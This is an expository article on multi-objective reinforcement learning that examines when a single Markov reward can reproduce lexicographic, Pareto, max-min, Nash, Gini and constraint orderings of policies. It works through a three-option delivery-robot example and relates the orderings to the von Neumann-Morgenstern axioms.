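# Lexicographic, Pareto and nonlinear welfare orderings over several objectives in sequential decisions

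## What does it mean to express several objectives as one reward?

Lexicographic, Pareto and nonlinear welfare orderings are rules for ranking courses of action that affect several objectives or several people. Economists and social choice theorists have studied them mostly for one-off decisions. In a sequential decision, an agent acts many times, and each act changes what it can do next. The usual tool for such decisions is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is ordinarily a single number. A designer with several objectives can combine them into one number and use the standard methods, or keep them separate and rank the agent's possible behaviours by some other rule. How much the designer loses by combining them depends on the rule the designer had in mind and on what it means for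 a reward to "express" a rule.

### Policies and returns

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a probability for each starting state. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probability of each next state, whatever happened earlier. The sets of states and actions are finite throughout.

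A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) start from the most general kind, a history-dependent policy, which assigns a probability to each action given everything that has happened so far. A stationary policy depends only on the current state and uses the same probabilities on every visit. A deterministic policy picks one action with certainty, while a randomised one may spread its probability over several. The number of policies that are both stationary and deterministic is finite but grows fast. Ten states with four actions each give $4^{10}$, about a million. From here on, "deterministic policy" means one that is also stationary.

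A Markov reward is a number that depends only on the current state and action. The agent adds up these rewards over time, multiplying a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

With several objectives, the reward is a vector with one entry per objective. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a month's work schedule for three employees who handle toxic substances. Each entry is the negative of one employee's daily dose. When the most skilled employee takes the most toxic task, the vector is (−17.5, −10, −8), leaving out random noise. If the most and least skilled employees swap tasks, it becomes (−2.5, −10, −56). The swap helps the first employee and badly hurts the third, and the vectors alone don't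 determine which schedule is better.

The return vector is the discounted sum of the reward vectors along one realised history. It is random because the transitions, and perhaps the policy, are random. Its mean under policy $\pi$ is the expected return vector, $J(\pi)$. Policies with the same $J(\pi)$ can have very different distributions of returns, and researchers disagree about whether welfare should depend on expected or realised returns. The definitions below use $J(\pi)$.

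### Why the attainable returns form a polytope

As a function of the action probabilities, $J(\pi)$ is awkward. A reward two steps away arrives only if the agent makes the right choice twice, so its expected value contains a product of two probabilities, and a longer problem contains longer products. A change of variables removes them. For each state $s$ and action $x$, define the occupancy measure of $\pi$ as

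$$\mu^\pi(s,x) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \Pr(s_t = s,\ x_t = x \mid \pi),$$

the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $x$ in state $s$. To compute the expected return for objective $i$, one can go through time step by step, or one can group together all the visits to the same state and action, count them with their discounts, and multiply by the reward that each visit brings. The second way gives

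$$J_i(\pi) = \sum_{s,x} \mu^\pi(s,x)\, R_i(s,x),$$

which is linear in $\mu^\pi$. The occupancy measure belongs to the policy and the environment, and the same one serves every objective. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) relies on this to treat the expected returns of several people as dot products of one shared vector with each person's own rewards.

It follows that a weighted sum of the objectives, $\sum_i w_i J_i$ with fixed weights $w_i$, is the expected return of the single Markov reward $\sum_i w_i R_i(s,x)$, so any standard algorithm can maximise it.

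A policy's occupancy measure must be non-negative, and the discounted time spent in each state must equal the probability of starting there plus $\gamma$ times the flow coming in from other visits. These are finitely many linear conditions, so the measures that satisfy them form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid with finitely many corners. Grand-Clément shows that every point $\mu$ of this polytope is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy. In state $s$, that policy chooses action $x$ with probability $\mu(s,x)$ divided by the total over all actions in $s$. If the agent never reaches $s$, any action probabilities work there. Stationary policies can therefore achieve every value of $J(\pi)$ that policies with memory can. The corners of the polytope come from deterministic policies.

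Different ways of randomising can produce the same occupancy measure. For example, suppose an agent is in a state where it can stay or leave for good, with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$. Always staying gives an occupancy of 10 for "stay", and leaving at once gives 1 for "leave". If the agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose one of these plans and then follows it throughout, its occupancy measure is their average, 5 for "stay" and 0.5 for "leave". The stationary policy with the same occupancy measure stays with probability 5/5.5, or 10/11, on each visit. The two policies therefore have the same expected return vector, but their realised returns are distributed differently.

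Since $J(\pi)$ is a linear function of the occupancy measure, the set of attainable expected return vectors is a linear image of the occupancy polytope. It is therefore a convex polytope, so any point between two attainable points is also attainable. Each corner comes from a deterministic policy, though some deterministic policies may give points in the interior. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) cites Feinberg and Rothblum for this older result. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, add that neighbouring corners almost always come from policies that differ in a single state, so an algorithm can move along the surface instead of searching all million or so deterministic policies. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective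 Markov Decision Processes*, prove matching results for long-run average costs, assuming that every stationary policy eventually settles into one recurring set of states.

All of this requires the objectives to share one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor. If two parties disagree about what actions do, they no longer share one occupancy measure. Grand-Clément gives an example with two opposite models of the same two actions, in which stationary policies reach only the points on a curve and the agent needs memory to reach points beyond it. Occupancy measures also differ between objectives with different discount factors. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) illustrates how complicated the attainable set can then become, using a process with deterministic transitions and discount factors of 3/4 and 1/2.

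### A delivery robot with one choice

In the smallest useful example, a robot that can serve two people, A and B, makes one choice and then the episode ends. Option a brings everything to A, with return vector (1, 0). Option b brings everything to B, with return vector (0, 1). Option c serves both but loses some return on the detour, giving (0.4, 0.4).

Discounting plays no part here, and the occupancy measure is just the three probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$ with which the robot picks each option. So

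$$J(\pi) = (p_a + 0.4\,p_c,\ \ p_b + 0.4\,p_c).$$

With A's expected return on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the attainable set is a triangle with corners at (1, 0) for policy a, (0, 1) for policy b and (0.4, 0.4) for policy c. The long side joins a to b, and the two returns add up to 1 everywhere along it. At c, which is nearer the origin, they add up to 0.8. Tossing a fair coin between a and b gives (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of the long side, which lies on the same diagonal as c but farther out.

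Now suppose A's return has weight $w_A$ and B's has weight $w_B$, with neither weight negative and at least one positive. Option a scores $w_A$, option b scores $w_B$, and option c scores $0.4(w_A + w_B)$. The larger weight is at least $0.5(w_A + w_B)$, which exceeds c's score, so no non-negative weighted sum selects c. The sum selects a when $w_A$ is larger and b when $w_B$ is larger, and the two tie when the weights are equal. Negative weights can select c, as when both are −1, but such a reward favors policies with lower returns.

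The coin toss gives both people more in expectation than c does, so rejecting c is right if the robot may randomise and people care only about expected deliveries. Rejecting c is less convincing where randomisation is unwelcome. Grand-Clément notes that a randomised policy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to explain in a setting such as the choice of medical treatments. Among the three deterministic policies, c is the only one that gives both people anything, but no choice of weights makes it optimal.

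The orderings that compete with the weighted sum have short definitions. In the table, "coin" is the fair toss between a and b.

| Ordering | Ranks one policy above another when it has | In the delivery example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | a higher total of returns, each times a fixed weight | equal weights: a, b and coin tie, c last |
| Lexicographic, A first | a higher return for A, or the same for A and a higher one for B | a, then coin, then c, then b |
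| Pareto dominance | at least as high a return for everyone and a higher one for someone | coin above c, no other pair ranked |
| Max-min | a higher return for the worst-off party | coin (0.5), c (0.4), a and b (0) |
| Nash welfare | a higher product of the returns | coin (0.25), c (0.16), a and b (0) |
| Generalized Gini | a higher weighted sum of returns sorted from worst to best, with the largest weight on the worst | weights 2/3 and 1/3: coin (0.5), c (0.4), a and b (0.33) |

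The last three orderings agree on this example, though they can differ on others. All three rank c above both a and b, which no non-negative weighted sum does, and all three rank the coin toss first. The best policy here mixes two options for two parties, in line with a general result. Luo and Pappas show that if a score over $K$ objectives always rises when one objective improves and the rest stay fixed, the best policy is a mix of at most $K$ deterministic ones.

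### Three senses of "express"

Suppose that the designer has chosen one of these orderings and wants to express it as a single Markov reward. The reward can be any function of state and action, not only a weighted sum of the original rewards. Whether it succeeds depends on how closely the designer requires it to agree with the ordering.

The weakest requirement is that the reward and the ordering have the same best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that this is almost trivial to meet if that policy is deterministic, because it is enough to assign a reward of 0 to each action the policy takes and −1 to every other action. For example, a reward of 0 for c and −1 for a and b makes c the unique best choice, which no non-negative weights on the objectives could do. But the designer has to know the best policy before writing such a reward.

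Skalse and Abate prove that the best policies for any reward are all the policies that choose only from a certain list of permitted actions in each state, so no reward makes a random mix the only best policy. Their example is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. In the delivery example, any reward for which the coin toss is best makes plain a and plain b just as good, whereas max-min, Nash and Gini all rank the coin toss strictly above both. These orderings therefore fail even the weakest demand once randomised policies are allowed.

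Agreement on the best behaviour, even where possible, does not settle how the other behaviours rank. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* with a small grid that has a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that idles at the start.

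A stronger demand is that the reward rank all policies, good and bad, exactly as the ordering does in the given environment. Skalse and Abate call an ordering "scalarizable" if one reward can replace the several without changing the ranking of policies, while the states, actions, transitions, starting distribution and discount factor stay the same. They prove that a single reward can reproduce only the rankings that some weighted sum of the objectives gives.

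They care about the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so it matters how the reward orders the imperfect policies that training might return. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) adopts policy orderings for the same reason. Suppose the delivery robot's designer puts A strictly first, and the reward is 1 for a, 0.9 for b and 0 for c. The best policy under this reward is a, as the designer wants. But if training never discovers a, perhaps because A's door is hard to find, the robot learns b, which brings A nothing, even though c was available and the designer prefers it.

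Whether a reward matches an ordering on all policies also depends on whether "all" includes randomised policies. Abel and colleagues consider rankings of deterministic policies only. In the delivery example, a reward of 1 for c and 0 for a and b ranks the three deterministic policies as max-min does, with c first and a and b tied. But this reward gives the coin toss a value of 0, below c, whereas max-min ranks the coin toss first.

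Exact agreement on every pair of policies is a strict standard. A reward fails it by misordering two terrible policies, even if the mistake never matters. But if the designer cannot predict which policy training will end with, it is hard to name a weaker condition that is safe in general. Meeting the standard also doesn't guarantee that training goes well. Abel and colleagues distinguish using a reward to define the task from using it to leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn quickly, and they study only the first.

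The strongest requirement is that one reward give the right ranking in every environment the agent might meet. A reward can reproduce an ordering in one environment by coincidence. For example, if option b is removed, A's reward alone reproduces the lexicographic ordering that puts A first. With only a and c left, whatever helps A hurts B, so two different policies never tie for A and the tie-break is never needed. This no longer holds once b is available again. Picking a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6 yields (0.4, 0.6), which ties with c for A and is better for B. The lexicographic ordering ranks this policy above c, but A's reward ranks the two equally.

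Abel and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can occur even when only the environment's dynamics change, not its states or actions. For some tasks, each of several environments has a reward that captures the task, but no single reward captures it in all of them. For a finite list of known environments, they also give an efficient algorithm that finds a common reward if one exists. Subramani and colleagues also consider all environments, but they let the designer choose a new reward for each one, which is an easier test. The difference matters to a designer who has to fix the reward before knowing where the robot will work.

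## Which orderings can a single reward reproduce?

In a given environment, a single reward can rank every policy correctly only if a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards gives the same ordering. Skalse and Abate's first theorem covers orderings that depend on a policy only through its expected returns $J_1(\pi),\dots,J_k(\pi)$ under reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_k$. If any Markov reward reproduces such an ordering, then so does $\sum_i w_i R_i$ for some fixed weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$.

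The converse holds because a weighted sum is itself a Markov reward. With ten states and four actions, a designer can choose 40 numbers in a reward function but only two in a weighted sum of two objectives. Even so, no choice of the 40 numbers reproduces Nash welfare or a strict priority unless some choice of the two weights also does.

The weights can be negative or zero, because the theorem does not assume that the ordering favors higher returns. Skalse and Abate present the result as the reinforcement-learning analogue of a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi on combining several individuals' utilities.

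### The proof

Suppose some reward $R$ reproduces the ordering. We can write $R$ and the $R_i$ as vectors with one entry per state and action. A policy with occupancy measure $\mu$ then has expected returns $R\cdot\mu$ and $R_i\cdot\mu$, which are linear functions of $\mu$ on the occupancy polytope.

Now take two policies with the same expected return vector. The ordering depends only on that vector, so it ties the two policies, and $R$ must tie them as well. (The paper's formal definition of an objective is loose enough to allow an ordering that separates such policies, but the proof relies on the tie.) So for any two occupancy measures $\mu$ and $\mu'$,

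$$R_i\cdot\mu = R_i\cdot\mu' \ \text{ for all } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad R\cdot\mu = R\cdot\mu'.$$

So far this holds only for vectors that some policy produces. The next step extends it to the polytope's affine hull, the smallest flat space that contains the polytope. Let $x$ and $x'$ be any two points of that space on which all $k$ objectives agree. They may have negative entries and so belong to no policy. Choose a point $m$ inside the polytope, away from its boundary, and pull both points towards it:

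$$m+\alpha(x-m) \quad\text{and}\quad m+\alpha(x'-m).$$

For small enough $\alpha>0$, both new points lie in the polytope. Each objective is linear, so it has the same value at both points. Hence $R$ also has the same value at both. Subtracting the contribution of $m$ and dividing by $\alpha$ gives $R\cdot x = R\cdot x'$.

The rest is linear algebra. Any movement within the flat space that leaves all $k$ objectives unchanged also leaves $R$ unchanged, and a linear function with that property must be a combination of the $k$ objectives, up to a constant. So there are weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$ such that, for every policy,

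$$R\cdot\mu^\pi = \sum_{i=1}^k w_i J_i(\pi) + b.$$

Adding $b$ to every policy's value changes no ranking, so $\sum_i w_i R_i$ ranks policies exactly as $R$ does.

The published proof has two fixable errors. It leaves out $b$, which is sometimes needed. For example, if $R$ is 1 at every step and all the original rewards are 0, then $R$ has an expected return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but every weighted sum has a return of 0.

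The other slip concerns the point $m$. Skalse and Abate cite a lemma from their earlier work as showing that the set of occupancy measures is open in its affine hull, meaning that every point has room around it in all directions. A closed polytope with more than one point can't be open in this sense. In the delivery example, the occupancy measures form the triangle of probabilities $(p_a, p_b, p_c)$, and at the corner where $p_a = 1$, any decrease in $p_b$ makes it negative. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the earlier paper, proves the narrower result that the occupancy measures of policies that take every action with positive probability form an open set. The proof needs only one point $m$, which any of those policies can supply. The earlier paper also assumes that the agent can reach every state, which is unnecessary here because every non-empty convex set has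 a point in its interior relative to its affine hull.

The theorem is false for deterministic policies alone. Suppose the delivery robot has a fourth option d, staying at the depot, with return vector (0, 0). Among the four deterministic policies, max-min ranks c first and ties the other three at 0. A reward of 1 for c and 0 for everything else reproduces this ranking, but no weighted sum does. Option d scores 0 under any weights, so a and b would also have to score 0, which makes both weights zero and gives c a score of 0 too. The theorem becomes true again once randomised policies are allowed, because the reward of 1 for c then misranks the coin toss between a and b.

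### Strict priorities, minimums, thresholds and constraints

If two policies tie under a Markov reward, every mixture of them ties with both. An ordering that ties two policies but ranks a mixture of them differently is therefore not scalarizable. In the delivery example, max-min, Nash welfare and generalized Gini welfare all tie a with b but rank the fair coin above both, so no Markov reward reproduces any of these orderings.

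A single reward can sometimes reproduce an ordering defined by a nonlinear formula. For example, the cube of $J_A+J_B$ is nonlinear but ranks policies exactly as $J_A+J_B$ does. Skalse and Abate therefore treat an ordering as linear if some strictly monotonic function of a weighted sum represents it. Using this definition, they examine four families of orderings and list the degenerate cases in which a single reward suffices.

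| Ordering | How it ranks policies | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | by $J_1$, with ties broken by $J_2$, and so on | leaving aside objectives that are the same for all policies, the objectives all rank policies in the same way or in exactly opposite ways |
| Max-min | by the lowest of the returns | one particular objective has the lowest return, or ties for it, under every policy |
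| Threshold counting | by how many objectives reach their thresholds, $J_i \ge c_i$ | each threshold is one that all policies reach or none does |
| Constraint | by $J_1$ below a threshold $c$, and by $J_2$ among policies that reach it | $J_1$ and $J_2$ rank policies in the same way, or $J_1$ never exceeds $c$, or $J_1$ never falls below $c$ |

Suppose the ordering is lexicographic, with A first. The policy that yields (0.4, 0.6) must then rank above option c, which yields (0.4, 0.4), so B's weight must be positive. Now let the robot choose a with a small probability $q$ and c otherwise. The returns are $(0.4+0.6q,\ 0.4-0.4q)$, and the lexicographic ordering ranks this policy above (0.4, 0.6) for every positive $q$ because A gets more than 0.4. As $q$ approaches zero, so does A's gain, but B's loss stays above 0.2. With any positive weight on B, the weighted sum therefore ranks these two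 policies incorrectly once $q$ is small enough. The earlier example without option b avoids this problem because the two people's returns then rank policies in opposite ways, which is one of the listed exceptions.

A single reward cannot reproduce threshold counting, because a count over $k$ objectives takes at most $k+1$ values. If expected reward differs between policies, it takes every value between its lowest and highest as the agent gradually shifts probability from the worst policy to the best. It therefore separates policies that the count ties.

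A constraint creates a different difficulty. If A must receive at least 0.4 and the robot should otherwise do its best for B, the ideal policy picks a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.6. This ordering ranks policies that give A less than 0.4 by A's return alone and all others by B's return alone, so no fixed pair of weights can be right in both regions.

Two of the stated exceptions need correcting. The list for max-min misses a case, which arises when B's reward is always double A's and some policies have positive returns while others have negative ones. A is worse off when returns are positive and B is worse off when they are negative, so neither is worst off under every policy. But the minimum rises whenever A's return rises, so A's reward alone reproduces the ordering.

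The listed exception for constraints is correct only if $J_1$ stays strictly below $c$. As stated, it also covers cases where $J_1$ reaches $c$ but never exceeds it, and there it can fail. Suppose $J_1$ is the robot's total deliveries to both people, $J_2$ is B's return, and the threshold is 1. No policy exceeds 1, so according to the exception, the reward for total deliveries should be enough. But every mixture of a and b reaches the threshold exactly, and the ordering ranks those mixtures by B's return, whereas the reward for total deliveries ties them. No other reward works either. Below the threshold, the ordering ties (0.7, 0.2) with (0.2, 0.7), so the reward can't give B's return any weight beyond its part in the total, but ranking the mixtures at the threshold requires that extra weight.

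Nash and Gini welfare, which are outside the four families, have similar degenerate cases that a single reward can reproduce. If A's return is the same positive number under every policy, Nash welfare ranks policies by B's return. If A is never better off than B, each keeps the same Gini weight under every policy, so Gini welfare ranks policies by an ordinary weighted sum of the two returns.

### Does the agent need to remember the past?

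Skalse and Abate also offer an intuition for these failures. Every Markov reward has an optimal stationary policy, but a max-min objective may seem to require memory. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to add one unit of reward to the first objective or the second. It seems natural for the agent to check which has received less before choosing.

This intuition is wrong for orderings defined on expected returns, which are the ones in the theorem. Stationary policies that randomise can attain every expected return vector that any policy can, so if some policy is best, a stationary one is equally good. In the repeated choice with $\gamma = 0.9$, the two expected returns always add up to 10, so the lower one can't exceed 5. An agent with no memory can reach that limit by tossing a fair coin at every step, which gives an expected return vector of (5, 5).

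Memory does help if the agent may not randomise. Its stationary policies then give only (10, 0) or (0, 10), each with a minimum of 0. Alternating between the two actions gives about (5.26, 4.74), which raises the minimum to about 4.74. Whenever $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, some fixed sequence of the two actions splits the total exactly in half. This follows from an argument that Skalse and Abate use to prove a different theorem.

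The fixed sequence also helps if the objective concerns realised returns, because it gives both parties 5 every time. The agent that tosses a coin at every step usually favors one party by luck, and the worse-off party's return averages only about 4.1.

The delivery robot acts only once and has no past to remember, yet no reward reproduces max-min for it. So a need for memory can't explain why max-min is unscalarizable in the theorem's sense.

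### When only the best policy has to match

A designer who needs a reward to reproduce only the best policy, not the full ranking, can easily find one when that policy is deterministic. But no reward makes a random mix the only optimum, as the rock, paper and scissors example showed. Skalse and Abate explain why in an appendix. All optimal policies share the same action values, where an action's value is the expected return from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. If an optimal policy randomises between two actions in a state it visits, both must have the highest value there, since otherwise the agent could do better by dropping the worse one. Always taking just one of them is therefore also optimal.

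In the delivery example, weights of (1, 1) give the fair coin the same value as plain a and plain b. The fair coin is the best policy for Nash welfare of expected returns, while plain a and plain b have the lowest Nash welfare possible. An agent trained on this reward could therefore learn either to toss the coin or never to visit B. Unequal weights are worse because they rule out the coin. At (1.01, 1), for example, plain a is the only optimum.

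Such weights exist for any policy on the Pareto front, the set of policies that no other policy dominates. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) cites a proof that weighted sums recover the whole front when the agent can use every randomised policy, but warns that this assumption may be too strong in practice. The returns of a policy on the front are a point on the outer surface of the polytope of returns, and some vector of positive weights is perpendicular to the surface there. If the point lies inside a flat side, all points on that side tie under those weights. The designer also has to know roughly where the best policy is to find the weights.

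Even for a deterministic policy, there may be no reward that makes it the only optimal policy. Two policies that differ only in a state that neither visits have the same expected return under every reward, so neither can be the only optimal one.

### Abel and colleagues' earlier result

Unvisited states already supplied one of the two main counterexamples in Abel and colleagues' 2021 paper, which asked what Markov rewards can express without starting from several objectives. There, a designer has a task in mind and looks for a reward that conveys it. The task takes one of three forms:

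- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should be optimal while every other policy is worse;
- a partial ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a partial ordering of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. An example is the task of getting to a goal safely in under thirty steps, or else merely to a subgoal in under twenty.

For each form, they prove there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward can express. Some tasks remain inexpressible even when the discount factor or the transition probabilities can be chosen along with the reward.

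In their other counterexample, an agent moves between two states and has the same two actions in each. The acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. If a reward makes both optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so the two policies that repeat the same action everywhere are optimal as well. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails in the same way. Four policies satisfy it, one per direction, and any reward that makes all four optimal also makes policies that change direction optimal.

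Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one. This helps with some tasks. If the only unacceptable policy in a two-state environment takes the second action in both states, giving that action a lower reward is enough. But no reward works for the task of taking different actions in the two states if the actions don't affect where the agent goes next. Each policy's value is then the sum of one term per state, so the values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, and the acceptable policies can't both be better than both of the others.

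These failures also occur when the acceptable policies are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. This fits the two-state example, since dissimilar policies have more combinations that must also be optimal. Abel and colleagues caution that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

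The check is efficient. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm computes the discounted visits of each acceptable policy and of every policy that differs from one of them in a single action. It then solves a linear program for a reward that makes the acceptable policies equally good and better than these neighbours. If the linear program has no solution, no such reward exists. The problem becomes NP-hard when the reward can take only finitely many values, so an efficient algorithm for that version is unlikely to exist.

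Abel and colleagues proved that inexpressible tasks exist and gave a way to test a particular one. Skalse and Abate added conditions for deciding, without a computation, whether a single reward can reproduce the orderings in a whole family, but they assumed that each ordering depends only on the expected returns. The delivery example has a single choice, so the designer can express any set of acceptable options by assigning 1 to each option in the set and 0 to the rest. Abel and Ho (2026) therefore overstate the earlier result when they restate it informally, in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, as a claim that every finite environment has some inexpressible set of acceptable policies.

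Other researchers have studied alternatives to a Markov reward. Skalse and Abate report that Shuwa Miura showed in 2022 that thresholds on several rewards can separate good policies from bad ones in strictly more cases than a single reward can. Subramani and colleagues compared, pair by pair, seventeen ways to specify an objective, including temporal logic and several multi-objective formats. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, infer a vector of rewards from human comparisons. The person may declare two trajectories incomparable, which no single number can represent.

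Other researchers have looked for the conditions on preferences that make a Markov reward possible. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), by Michael Bowling and colleagues, allows policies that depend on the whole history and a discount that can vary from step to step. As Abel and Ho summarise the result, a Markov reward can represent a preference over policies exactly when the preference satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about how value combines over time.

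## Which rationality assumption does each ordering break?

A policy gives each possible history a probability, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery over histories. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's preferences over lotteries amount to maximising the average of some number. Write $P \succsim Q$ if lottery $P$ is at least as good as lottery $Q$, $P \sim Q$ if each is at least as good as the other, and $P \succ Q$ if only $P$ is. The lottery $pP+(1-p)R$ runs $P$ with probability $p$ and $R$ otherwise. Their theorem has four axioms, which must hold for all lotteries:

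- Completeness: every pair has a ranking, so $P \succsim Q$ or $Q \succsim P$.
- Transitivity: if $P \succsim Q$ and $Q \succsim R$, then $P \succsim R$.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery leaves their ranking unchanged. For $0<p<1$, $P \succsim Q$ exactly when $pP+(1-p)R \succsim pQ+(1-p)R$.
- Continuity: a lottery ranked between two others ties with some mixture of them. If $P \succsim Q \succsim R$, then $pP+(1-p)R \sim Q$ for some $p$ between 0 and 1.

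Preferences satisfy all four assumptions exactly when each history $h$ has a utility $u(h)$ such that the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility.

Independence is the least obvious of the four. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend it by imagining that someone has tossed a coin to decide between the shared lottery $R$ and the other lottery, $P$ or $Q$, but has not revealed the result. The person's preference between $P$ and $Q$ matters only if the coin toss did not select $R$, and in that case the person faces the original choice between $P$ and $Q$.

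### From utility to reward

The four axioms alone do not guarantee a Markov reward, because $u$ may depend on the whole history in any way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that one can always give the agent a reward of $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$ for taking step $t$ after history $h$. These rewards add up to the right total, but calculating them may require remembering the whole history.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom called memorylessness, which says that a past step should not change the ranking of possible futures:

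$$P \succsim Q \iff t\cdot P \succsim t\cdot Q,$$

where $t\cdot P$ is the lottery $P$ with step $t$ placed in front of every history. They prove that utility then takes the form $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+m(t)\,u(h)$, with a reward $r(t)$ and a positive multiplier $m(t)$ for each step. The multiplier may vary from step to step and may exceed 1, so this is more general than a fixed discount factor.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a different fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which brings in the discount factor directly:

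$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(t\cdot P)+\tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}Q \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(t\cdot Q)+\tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}P.$$

In terms of utility, this becomes $u(t\cdot P)-u(t\cdot Q)=\gamma\,[u(P)-u(Q)]$, so putting a step in front shrinks every difference by the factor $\gamma$. If $Q$ is the empty history, with utility 0, and $r(t)$ is the utility of $t$ alone, then $u(t\cdot P)=r(t)+\gamma u(P)$. Applying this repeatedly gives a discounted sum of rewards. The paper lets $\gamma$ depend on the step. An ordinary Markov reward needs the same $\gamma$ at every step, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the axiom in that form.

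One of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples, the task of taking different actions in two states, also breaks the fifth axiom. The designer prefers whichever of the two actions the agent has not already taken, so the ranking depends on the past. Their counterexample with an unvisited state breaks none of the five axioms. It ranks two policies differently even though they produce the same histories, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* rules this out by assuming that preferences are about histories.

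### What each ordering gives up

In the delivery example, every policy is a lottery over the three options a, b and c, so the axioms apply to policies directly.

Pareto dominance breaks completeness because it ranks neither a above b nor b above a. Treating unranked pairs as ties would break transitivity instead. Policy b would then tie with both c and the fair coin, even though the coin dominates c.

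Pareto dominance also breaks the version of continuity that requires any option ranked between two others to tie with some mixture of them. Picking a, b and c with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 yields (0.5, 0.4), which is better than c and worse than the coin. Every mixture of the coin and c gives A and B equal returns, so none of them ties with (0.5, 0.4). *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses another version of continuity, which requires that if every option in a convergent sequence is at least as good as $Q$, the limit is too. Pareto dominance satisfies that version.

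The lexicographic ordering with A first fails continuity in both versions. It ranks a above c and c above b. A mixture that picks a with probability $p$ and b otherwise yields $(p, 1-p)$, which is worse than c when $p$ is below 0.4 and better when $p$ is 0.4 or more, because the tie-break favors the mixture at 0.4. No value of $p$ therefore gives a tie. The ordering satisfies the other three axioms, and Melvin Hausner proved in the 1950s that any preferences satisfying those three have a lexicographic representation. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability, as between a and b under Pareto dominance, nor incommensurability, where no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another.

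Max-min, Nash and Gini welfare of expected returns all satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity, but they break independence. All three tie a with b, so independence requires another tie after each is mixed equally with a. Mixing a with itself gives a, while mixing b with a gives a fair coin flip between the two, and all three rank the coin flip above a. Many people find this violation reasonable, since the coin flip gives both recipients a chance.

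An ordering with a constraint breaks both independence and continuity. Suppose again that A must receive at least 0.4 and the robot should otherwise do its best for B. Option c meets the constraint and b does not, so c ranks above b. Mixing each equally with a gives (0.7, 0.2) for c and (0.5, 0.5) for b. Both mixtures meet the constraint, and the one with b is better for B, so the ranking reverses, which violates independence.

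Continuity fails near the limit. The policy that yields (0.4, 0.6) ranks above c, and c ranks above b. Mixing even a little b into the first policy takes A below 0.4, so the result jumps from ranking above c to ranking below it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* illustrates both failures with a different example, but that example is inconsistent because the same history has to satisfy the constraint in the first half and violate it in the second.

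Expected Nash welfare multiplies the two returns in each history and then averages the products. It is an expected utility, with $u(h)$ equal to the product, so it satisfies all four axioms. The fair coin now scores 0, since one person gets nothing however it lands, and it ties with a and b as independence requires. Expected Nash welfare breaks memorylessness when the robot makes two deliveries. After a, choosing a again gives (2, 0), with a product of 0, while choosing b gives (1, 1), with a product of 1. After b, the ranking reverses, but memorylessness requires a and b to rank the same way in both cases. No discount factor satisfies γ-indifference either, because a and b alone both have utility 0, and $\gamma$ times that difference of 0 cannot equal the difference of 1 after a.

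Max-min, Nash and Gini welfare of expected returns break memorylessness for the same reason, and so does the constraint. Once A has received a delivery, b ranks above c, but c ranks above b when the robot makes only one delivery.

| Ordering | Axioms it breaks | What a best policy may need |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | none | neither randomising nor memory |
| Pareto dominance | completeness, and continuity in the tie version | often no single best policy, but some undominated policy needs neither |
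| Lexicographic | continuity | neither randomising nor memory |
| Constraint | independence, continuity, memorylessness | randomising |
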